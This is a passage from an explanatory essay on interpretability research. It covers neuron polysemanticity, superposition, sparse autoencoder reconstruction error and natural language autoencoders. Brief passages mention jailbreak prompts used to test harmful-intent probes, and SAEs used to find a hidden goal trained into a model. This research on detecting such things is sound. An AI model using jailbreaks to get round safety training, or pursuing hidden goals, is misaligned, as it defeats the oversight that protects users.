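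The label also doesn't identify a cause, since neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that this can happen when a layer stores concepts along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two concepts along the two diagonals of the plane. Each concept activates both neurons, so both are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer holds no more concepts than it has dimensions. The essay lists two other possible causes, which are features that aren't directions and networks that build representations out of parts without having separate features.

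### Four explanations for one neuron

Suppose a neuron in the recipe model is strongly active on "pour the lime juice over the raw fish" and on "fry the eggs", and a person reading them sees no connection.

If superposition is responsible, the two concepts share the neuron because they rarely appear in the same recipe, and later layers use other neurons to distinguish them. Training could just as well have paired raw fish with preheating the oven, so the pairing is almost no evidence of how the model sorts recipes.

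Alternatively, the neuron may represent one concept that this person doesn't recognise. Acid and heat both make protein set, which is why raw fish turns white and firm in lime juice. If the concept is protein setting, the neuron should also be active on text about poaching chicken, and inactive on text about lime juice in a cocktail or frying onions. A food chemist would probably spot the pattern quickly.

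The neuron may also have come to respond to more things gradually, each related to the one before. Early in training it might have responded only to passages about raw fish in lime juice, then to passages about any fish that turns white as it cooks, and later to ones about egg whites in a pan. Researchers could check this by running the same passages through copies of the model saved during training.

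Finally, the passages may seem unrelated because the software displays only the text before each activation. If both passages continue with "until opaque", the neuron may simply be predicting that phrase.

Only an unrecognised concept would be direct evidence of an alien one, and only if people still failed to grasp it after trying. In superposition, the concepts in the mixture may all be familiar. Growth is harder to classify, because people can follow each step but have no category that matches the whole range. The classification then depends on how later layers use the neuron. If they process fish in lime juice and frying eggs the same way, the model has a category with unfamiliar boundaries, but if they use other neurons to separate the two, the concepts only share a neuron.

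The best-known polysemantic neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, and researchers long cited it as a mixture of unrelated things. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, has since argued that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. If he is right, it represents a single concept that anyone can recognise once it is pointed out.

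### The case for neurons

Cammarata made the wider argument in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He claims that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly, without first training an SAE.

His figures count neuron poles. In many current models, a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream **x** and multiplies them:

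a = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate that is nearly closed when **g** · **x** is well below zero. The second factor can have either sign, and so can the activation a. The neuron then adds a**w** to the stream, where **w** is a fixed vector, so the sign of a determines whether the stream is pushed along **w** or in the opposite direction. These two directions are the neuron's poles, and they can have different functions. Counting the poles separately is reasonable, but it also makes it easier for each unit to appear to have only one function.

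Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The essay contrasts these figures with two results from 2023. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron scored 0 in Bricken and colleagues' ratings. The gap is large, but it doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become, because the models, tools and questions all differ. For example, a neuron can have one main function even if its description predicts its activity poorly.

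Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from vision models. When he and colleagues first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He then trained versions with later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, and found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the problem, better architecture alone shouldn't have fixed it. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broad categories, such as cars in general, where the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated things, but Cammarata saw it combine related ones. Language models may behave differently, since they have to store a vast number of facts.

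Cammarata also withdraws an example of his own. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they presented it as superposition. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but he now says that no later neurons use it. He knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread across unrelated neurons and then recovered.

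### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to growth by related steps, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find nothing in common between them. An illustration in his essay shows a similar chain from the Japanese character 崎 to "-saki", then to Miyazaki and to Nausicaä, the heroine of one of Hayao Miyazaki's films.

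If a neuron comes to respond to a second thing through superposition, that thing should be unrelated to the first, whereas if it does so through growth, the new thing should be similar to something the neuron already responded to. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, tracked the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find, and saw them begin responding to things similar to those they already responded to.

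Someone who knows two things a neuron responds to can nearly always invent a chain of steps linking them. A fair control would take things that different neurons respond to, pair them at random, and ask people to find links in both the real and random pairs without knowing which are which. If they linked the random pairs nearly as often as the real ones, the links in the real pairs would be little evidence of a relationship. Tracking a neuron during training gives better evidence than examining its final activations, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order.

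A neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" would fail most tests for a single human concept, but it is a poor candidate for an alien one because a person can explain it in one sentence. Its range resembles that of a word whose meaning has spread, as "mouth" has from faces to rivers and caves.

### Sparsity, modes and descriptions

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more formal test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They asked whether neurons' weak activations matter, whether each neuron has few enough roles to list, and whether a short description can predict its activity.

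Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a description of those extremes covers most of the neuron's effect on the output.

Tigges and colleagues identified a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier components drove each strong activation and which later components used the result. They call a group of activations with similar patterns a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the rest, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The method doesn't require the texts to look alike, so it could in principle find a neuron that has one role but responds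 to texts nobody can connect. This would be a much better sign of an unfamiliar concept than a set of seemingly unrelated texts alone.

They then had AI research agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. As with SAE features, if a neuron fires rarely, most of the passages flagged using a description this accurate can still be false alarms.

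Another test avoids that weakness. The researchers switched a neuron off, which worsened the model's predictions, then replaced its strong activations with values that a judge simulated from the description. The simulated values repaired 73 percent of the damage that this procedure could repair. This is much better than Paulo and Belrose's result for Pythia, but they replaced a whole layer at once, not a single neuron. Language models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions fit only familiar examples.

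### What a neuron adds to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so inputs that look unrelated may simply require the same output.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on prompts about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, it promotes "John" as an output. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name. Because the neuron has two unrelated kinds of input but one output, it counts as polysemantic only when judged by its inputs.

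In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing a lot of them. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

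They read the outputs with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a vector inclines the model to say. It averages over many token positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. More fundamentally, the J-lens can only describe an output in words. If no word were close to a neuron's output, the J-lens might return an unreadable list, and a count of unrelated pairs might not include it. The 1 percent figure is therefore good evidence against arbitrary mixing, but weaker evidence against concepts without names.

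Neurons also proved useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods, which suggests the labels described real effects.

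### Objections to the 2026 results

The 90 percent estimate depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges in a note. The figure is higher if closely related idioms in two languages count as one job than if they count as two. Including weak activations tends to add related things, such as MAGA hats for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. He thinks no single score matters much and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes how methods that require one description per neuron produce vague generalisations that miss its specific patterns. A label such as "technical text" could make a neuron with three unrelated jobs appear to have only one.

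The audits were also small. Cammarata found that about 97 percent of neurons were something other than arbitrary mixtures in the sets he examined more closely, but he calls these sets "relatively small samples". If an audit of 100 randomly chosen poles left 3 unexplained, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles (64 layers of 25,600 neurons, with two poles each), so the number unexplained could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 280,000.

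Any method that searches for descriptions will find some that fit by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analyses didn't correct for the number of comparisons, they found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. For neurons, the natural alternative is a random direction, meaning an arbitrary mixture of many neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines. Neurons are special units only if they have fewer modes and more accurate descriptions than such mixtures, and the 2013 study of vision models found no such advantage.

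The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is most valuable in situations nobody has seen before, and proposes testing neurons on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Ordinary text could make a neuron with an unfamiliar concept look ordinary, just as random recipes would hide that a "dessert" concept includes honey-glazed ham. Tigges and colleagues wrote text that beat their whole corpus, which supports their descriptions but also shows that 10 billion tokens don't cover everything a neuron can respond to.

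The most detailed reply so far concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in all four families of dense models. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could follow a computation with 286,000 parts for each token.

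The same study found that the headline result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out one expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons that must be kept from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent, or to 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent cleanness came from the router, which sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't checked this in Goodfire's model and has announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent estimate.

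Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want that independent check. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire has no long-standing stake in neurons. It built an earlier product on SAE features, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, and had withdrawn that product by February 2026. Shone and Dunlap's results also come from outside the company, as does earlier work by the research group Transluce, which found sparse circuits made of neurons.

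### Where superposition may survive

Other researchers were less convinced that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. That doesn't strictly contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, because knowing what a neuron mainly does is much less than knowing how it works with the others. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

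Older evidence also suggests that whether neurons respond to several unrelated things varies with depth. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons, and varied the limit. They found signs of superposition in early layers, where detecting a feature took a combination of neurons. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to single features. Averaging over a whole model could hide this difference.

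Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which would make both sides partly right. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more because it has few dimensions, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. One would expect more components than neurons if there were more concepts than neurons.

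This would weaken the case only for SAEs trained on MLP neurons, which might have been replacing units that people could have interpreted directly. The residual stream would still need to be decomposed, so dictionaries like those for Claude 3 Sonnet would still be useful.

### What the unexplained neurons could be

If Cammarata is right, the unexplained poles in Qwen3-32B form a fixed list of about 65,000 to 130,000, or two to four percent of the total. Researchers can re-examine each one with better tools, more varied text and copies of the model from earlier in training. Most would probably turn out to have familiar functions, as the car and cat neuron did. A pole would be a serious candidate for an alien concept if it stayed unexplained, had one consistent role in the computation and strongly affected the output.

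But the other 90 percent could also contain concepts with shifted boundaries. A neuron with "one main job" can still have small offshoots, as a "dessert" neuron would if it also responded to honey-glazed ham. The estimate also provides little evidence about unfamiliar procedures, which a model can build from neurons that all have accurate labels.

If defenders of superposition are right, an unexplained neuron is much weaker evidence of an alien concept, because it may carry several familiar concepts that can be identified only in combination with other neurons. The search for alien concepts would then have to rely on dictionaries, which miss some concepts and merge others. Weak activations would also deserve more attention, because many of them together could represent something that no single neuron does. The 2.9 percent rise in loss limits how much they matter on average in one model, but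 their effects on rare inputs could still be large.

Neurons and SAE features have different weaknesses, so each can be used to check the other. If an SAE feature has no clear description but the neurons that produce it do, the fault is probably in the SAE. A pattern is a better candidate for an alien concept if both methods fail to explain it than if only one fails.

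## What the dictionary leaves unexplained

Researchers can only inspect features they have found, and no dictionary completely reconstructs a model's activations. If a dictionary explains 70 percent of the variance in those activations, the other 30 percent is not necessarily foreign to people. "Unexplained" can refer to variation that the reconstruction misses, performance that the model loses when it runs on the reconstruction, or concepts that have no feature of their own. A dictionary can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

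### Unexplained variance

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1 − FVE, or the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.

In 2024, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. Some newer SAEs leave far less. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs that explain 99.96 percent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, but about 99.9 percent of that variance lies along a single direction. This is because a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, have enormous values in a handful of dimensions. Other tokens attend to the tokens with these massive activations, which can be nearly the same whatever the text is about.

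If *w* is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the total splits into two parts:

FVU = *w* × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − *w*) × FVU(everything else)

The SAE reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the error. The SAE leaves 33 percent of the remaining variance unexplained, but that remainder is only about 0.11 percent of the total variance, so the reported error is about 0.04 percent. This is roughly 890 times smaller than the error in the part of the activation that varies with the text.

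Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs with 64 active features left 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Their dictionaries were small, with four features per dimension, so larger ones would probably do better. The dominant direction lowers the reported error of some published dictionaries more than others. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside that direction is typically about twice the reported error, while in the original Gemma Scope the two are almost the same. For a set of Qwen dictionaries, the error outside that direction is about 99 times the reported error, but the two nearly match when the most extreme 0.8 percent of activations are left out.

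The formula also varies. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) divides by the squared length of the activations without subtracting their average, so reproducing the average raises an SAE's score. Its SAEs reconstruct massive activations poorly, and a few tokens with such activations can lower the score of an SAE that does well on ordinary text.

Some of the error comes from wasted capacity. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE can use about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards. With dictionaries of the same size, the error in everything else fell by 34 percent in Qwen and by 0.8 to 5 percent in the other models.

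The features that rebuild the dominant direction could easily be mistaken for alien concepts. They make up about 1 percent of a dictionary and differ between training runs, yet ablating one can do great damage. This is largely because they offset one another in other directions, and removing one upsets that balance. In Pythia-1.4B, descriptions of the 100 features whose removal did the most harm scored 0.55 on a test where chance is 0.5. When the SAE no longer had to rebuild the dominant direction, the score rose to 0.73. A search for influential features that nobody can describe would have found many of these fragments of the dominant direction.

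### Lost performance

Write L for the model's normal prediction loss, L(SAE) for its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L(0) for its loss when zeros do. Papers report either the rise in loss or a score:

rise in loss = L(SAE) − L

share of loss recovered = (L(0) − L(SAE)) / (L(0) − L)

The 16-million-feature dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 in 2024 recovers 98.2 percent of the loss, measured against a baseline that replaces the activation with zeros. They thought this number was misleading, because the zeros do so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They therefore also compared the result with models trained using less computation. With the reconstruction in place of the activation, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a language model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation.

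The two results are compatible. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12. Failing to recover 1.8 percent of the difference raises the loss by 0.18. A model's loss falls slowly as training computation grows, so a rise of that size can cancel most of the benefit of training. The figure covers only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and SAEs have improved since. For example, Delisle and Tan's correction reduced the harm from inserting an SAE by up to 44 percent.

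SAEs that explain more of the variance in a model's activations often preserve more of the model's performance. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between the two among SAEs of different sizes with the same number of active features. This relationship can fail when the SAEs differ in other ways, because squared error doesn't account for which variation the model uses. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs for several layers of Pythia-1.4B after removing whatever a linear map can predict from the layers before. These SAEs explain less of the variance than ordinary ones, but the model predicts text better when they replace several layers at once.

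### Concepts with no feature

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. To find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature, they searched for features representing individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. How often a concept appeared mattered most. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working features.

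The smallest dictionary had about 1 million working features, so its threshold was roughly one mention per million tokens. The largest had about 12 million, so its threshold was about one mention per 12 million tokens. A regional cheese whose name appears once in a billion tokens would be about 80 times too rare for the largest dictionary. An even chance of a feature for that cheese would require about a billion working features, or nearly 3 billion in total if 65 percent were dead, as in the largest dictionary. The SAE would also need enough examples to learn from, and the cheese would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4.

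The missing feature would barely affect FVU. Even if the reconstruction lost half the variance whenever the cheese was mentioned, FVU would rise by only about one part in 2 billion. Missing a million equally rare concepts would add 0.05 percent. A dictionary can therefore lack a great many rare concepts and still explain nearly all the variance.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Features for blue cheese, sheep's milk and a mountain region might do the same for a particular cheese. Still, they thought their dictionaries probably had orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them all with the methods of the time would take far more computation than training the model took.

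Tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, show that a dictionary can explain much of the variance while recovering few of those features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with the same number of features. When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, and one of the three recovered only 3. The top-k design recovered 99.9 percent. With more realistic frequencies, all four explained 71 percent of the variance, but the top-k design recovered only 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent. The true directions in these tests were random and unrelated to one another, which real concepts probably aren't.

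The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar gap in a real network, a transformer trained to play chess. On a test of how well single features identified properties of the board, the best dictionary scored 0.48, while linear probes scored 0.98. The model held the information in a form that linear probes could recover, and people had already defined every property. Probes were less accurate on some strategic concepts, and the dictionaries also did worst on those. A missing feature can therefore also mean that the model represents the concept weakly.

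### Errors that a linear map can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error itself, mostly in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original activation:

**x** − **x′** = B**x** + **r**

B**x** is the linear part of the error and **r** is the nonlinear part. If an SAE lacks a feature, the error should contain that feature's direction multiplied by the feature's strength. When the direction is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, a linear map can recover that strength from the activation, so missing features should mostly end up in the linear part.

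The linear part accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A single weighted sum of the activation's values explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length. Small and large dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, when dictionaries grew but the number of active features was held fixed, the linear part shrank while the nonlinear part stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat. If the trend in the middle layers continues, larger dictionaries will capture more of the missing features but will not reduce the nonlinear part.

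Gao and colleagues had already seen signs of such a floor. The formula they fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries implies that, with 128 features active per token, about 18 percent of the variance would stay unexplained however large the dictionary became. The formula gives about 23 percent for a dictionary of 16 million features, so most of the error at that size would remain in any larger dictionary. The 18 percent floor is an extrapolation, and allowing more active features lowers it.

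Engels and colleagues tested in several ways whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. They trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's error, leaving 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59 percent for the nonlinear part. Descriptions of the features from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points better at predicting activity. These differences are small, but the researchers conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer unlearned features.

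An error can also be nonlinear when no concept is missing. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, with two concepts active in one input out of ten, the encoder found every concept but estimated their strengths incorrectly. A linear map could predict only 10 percent of the resulting error. A better search for the strengths would remove that error. When Engels and colleagues tried such a search on the Gemma dictionaries, the total error fell by 3 to 5 percent and the nonlinear part hardly changed, so incorrect strengths are probably not its main cause.

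### Dense features and curved structure

The nonlinear part might come from features that are active most of the time. A sparse code has to describe each token with a few features, so it has little room for information present on nearly every token. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that common SAE designs still learn some dense features, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. When they changed the training penalty to suppress these features, reconstruction got only slightly worse. A reader of their post objected that the features might be the axes of a space the model uses constantly, in which case splitting them into rarer features would move the dictionary further from the model's own structure. The researchers agreed that this was plausible.

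Some dense features have a mundane explanation. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study that found pairs of them in Gemma Scope pointing opposite ways along the dominant direction. But sparsity makes a dictionary less likely to contain a concept that the model applies to almost every token, so dense structure is a more plausible place to find an undiscovered alien concept than the long tail of rare concepts.

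Curved structure is another possible source of error. Suppose a model represents a repeating quantity as a point on a circle, and an SAE can use only one feature at a time. With 8 evenly spaced features, each covering part of the circle, the SAE leaves about 5 percent of the variance unexplained, and with 16 it leaves about 1.3 percent. The error from a curve alone therefore shrinks quickly toward zero as the dictionary grows.

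A curved surface is harder to cover with features when it has many dimensions. Doubling the number of features cuts the error by about 75 percent on a circle, but by only about 13 percent on a smooth ten-dimensional surface. Error that falls this slowly could look like it has reached a floor over the range of dictionary sizes that researchers can train. Curvature also has no particular connection with alien concepts, since people understand circular quantities such as the day of the week.

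### A comparison with simple probes

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features help recognise when a user wants a chatbot to do harm. They expected the features to have an advantage in unfamiliar situations. If a few features captured the concepts involved, a classifier restricted to those features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts, drawn from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's safety training. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a count of its words. For the hardest test, they used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training.

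An ordinary linear probe on the activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even on the hardest test. It scored above 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. The best single SAE feature didn't fit even the training examples well. Classifiers that used about 20 features did fit them, but were clearly worse than the probe on new collections of prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

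The researchers also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. On prompts like those in training, it scored 0.002 lower than the probe trained on the original activations. On the new collections it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the SAE's extra training. The remainder therefore contained information about harmful intent that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but was more useful on unfamiliar ones. Harmful intent is a concept people have, and a probe could detect it almost perfectly.

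Smith and colleagues list several explanations for the poor results. The SAE may have failed to learn the right features, or learned accidental patterns as readily as meaningful ones. Or the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. A reader of the post suggested that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which matches the human one in 98 percent of cases. This would be an example of shifted boundaries. An SAE that found this concept would do worse than a probe trained on human labels, even though it described the model correctly. The reader proposed checking this by predicting the model's later behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the human label.

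Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment wasn't a fair test of whether SAEs decompose activations well, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, and that the team had changed its mind because of many results, not just this one. One came from a parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting accidental patterns in a dataset.

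The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, it announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would stop aiming for a complete account of how networks work and would judge methods by their results on concrete tasks. It said that in 2024 it had put too much effort into improving reconstruction at a given sparsity without knowing how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. It still considered SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for the same purpose.

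### From unexplained to alien

Inferring "30 percent alien" from "30 percent unexplained" assumes, among other things, that variance measures conceptual content. Yet in Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction with little connection to the text carries 99.9 percent of the variance. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that SAEs explained about the same share of variance in a trained Pythia-70M as in an untrained copy. The untrained copy had learned no concepts, so the variance its SAE left unexplained could not have come from learned concepts that people lack.

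Another problem with the inference is that much of the unexplained share depends on the tool rather than the model. The share changes with the number of active features, the size of the dictionary and the treatment of extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan also tried rescaling activations before training so that all directions varied about equally. This reduced the error outside Qwen's dominant direction by 39 percent but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Qwen's concepts did not change, so the two scores cannot both measure how many of them are foreign.

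An SAE's reconstruction error can have causes other than missing concepts. The encoder may misestimate how strongly features are active, straight directions may fit a curved arrangement imperfectly, or a token may need more features than the SAE allows. Where researchers have identified missing concepts, these have been familiar ones, such as London boroughs and positions on a chessboard. This is weaker evidence against alien concepts than it looks, because researchers could only check for concepts they already had in mind.

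The explained part could contain alien concepts too. A feature can reconstruct its share of an activation perfectly and still have boundaries shifted from those of a human concept, or have no clear description. So the unexplained share is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much of a model is alien.

### Whether the remainder is noise

The opposite conclusion, that the remainder is meaningless and safe to ignore, has some support. Gao and colleagues suggested that random noise in the activations could explain the floor in their results, since noise has no structure for a larger dictionary to learn. A small part of the remainder could well be noise.

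Removing the error worsened GPT-4's predictions, so the error can't all be noise that the model ignores. Engels and colleagues also added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction separately. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, so even the part that larger dictionaries fail to capture affects the model's predictions.

This evidence is limited because a reconstruction may disrupt later layers by being an unusual kind of activation, whether or not the missing part carried useful information. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier finding that reconstruction errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes toward another real activation. SAE errors may therefore be no more harmful than other realistic changes, but they still look more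 like meaningful changes than random ones.

Two other results don't depend on a rise in overall loss. The probes for harmful intent lost accuracy because the reconstructions lacked information about a specific concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments that used SAE features, with each layer's error as an extra component, to trace how a small model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Removing these errors, which nobody had interpreted, from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable features were not sufficient on their own.

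The remainder therefore contains structure that the model uses, and at least some of it concerns familiar concepts. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, and language models could describe many of the resulting features, including features from the nonlinear part. But the new SAEs left more than half the variance in each part unexplained, and nobody has shown what that variance consists of.

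## How much of an activation can be put into words

An SAE describes an activation only through its features, which someone still has to label. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two tools that turn an activation into words directly. The first produces English descriptions that can be used to reconstruct 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a model's activations. The second identifies directions that dispose the model to say particular words, and these account for at most 10 percent of the variance. The two figures are compatible because the first concerns what an observer can say about a model's state, while the second concerns what the model is ready to say.

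### Using a rule and stating it

English speakers say "a big red balloon" and almost never "a red big balloon". Few of them could state the rule that size comes before colour, although a linguist who studies enough examples can do so easily. The rule is familiar, in every sense that matters here, even to speakers who can't state it.

A model can also use a concept without being able to describe it. The recipe model might use its feature for irreversible steps to decide where to write a warning, yet answer at random when asked whether a step can be undone. People could still describe the concept.

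A representation is verbalizable if the model can put it into words, and describable if an observer can. Only a representation that observers fail to describe could be evidence of an alien concept.

### Rebuilding an activation from text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the SAE's list of active features with a passage of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes a description. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, turns the description back into a list of numbers. Training reduces the squared distance between this reconstruction and the original activation,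 and the paper reports the result as FVE, as for an SAE.

Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense when used as verbalizers, because a language model has never encountered one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a token's embedding. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this training, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

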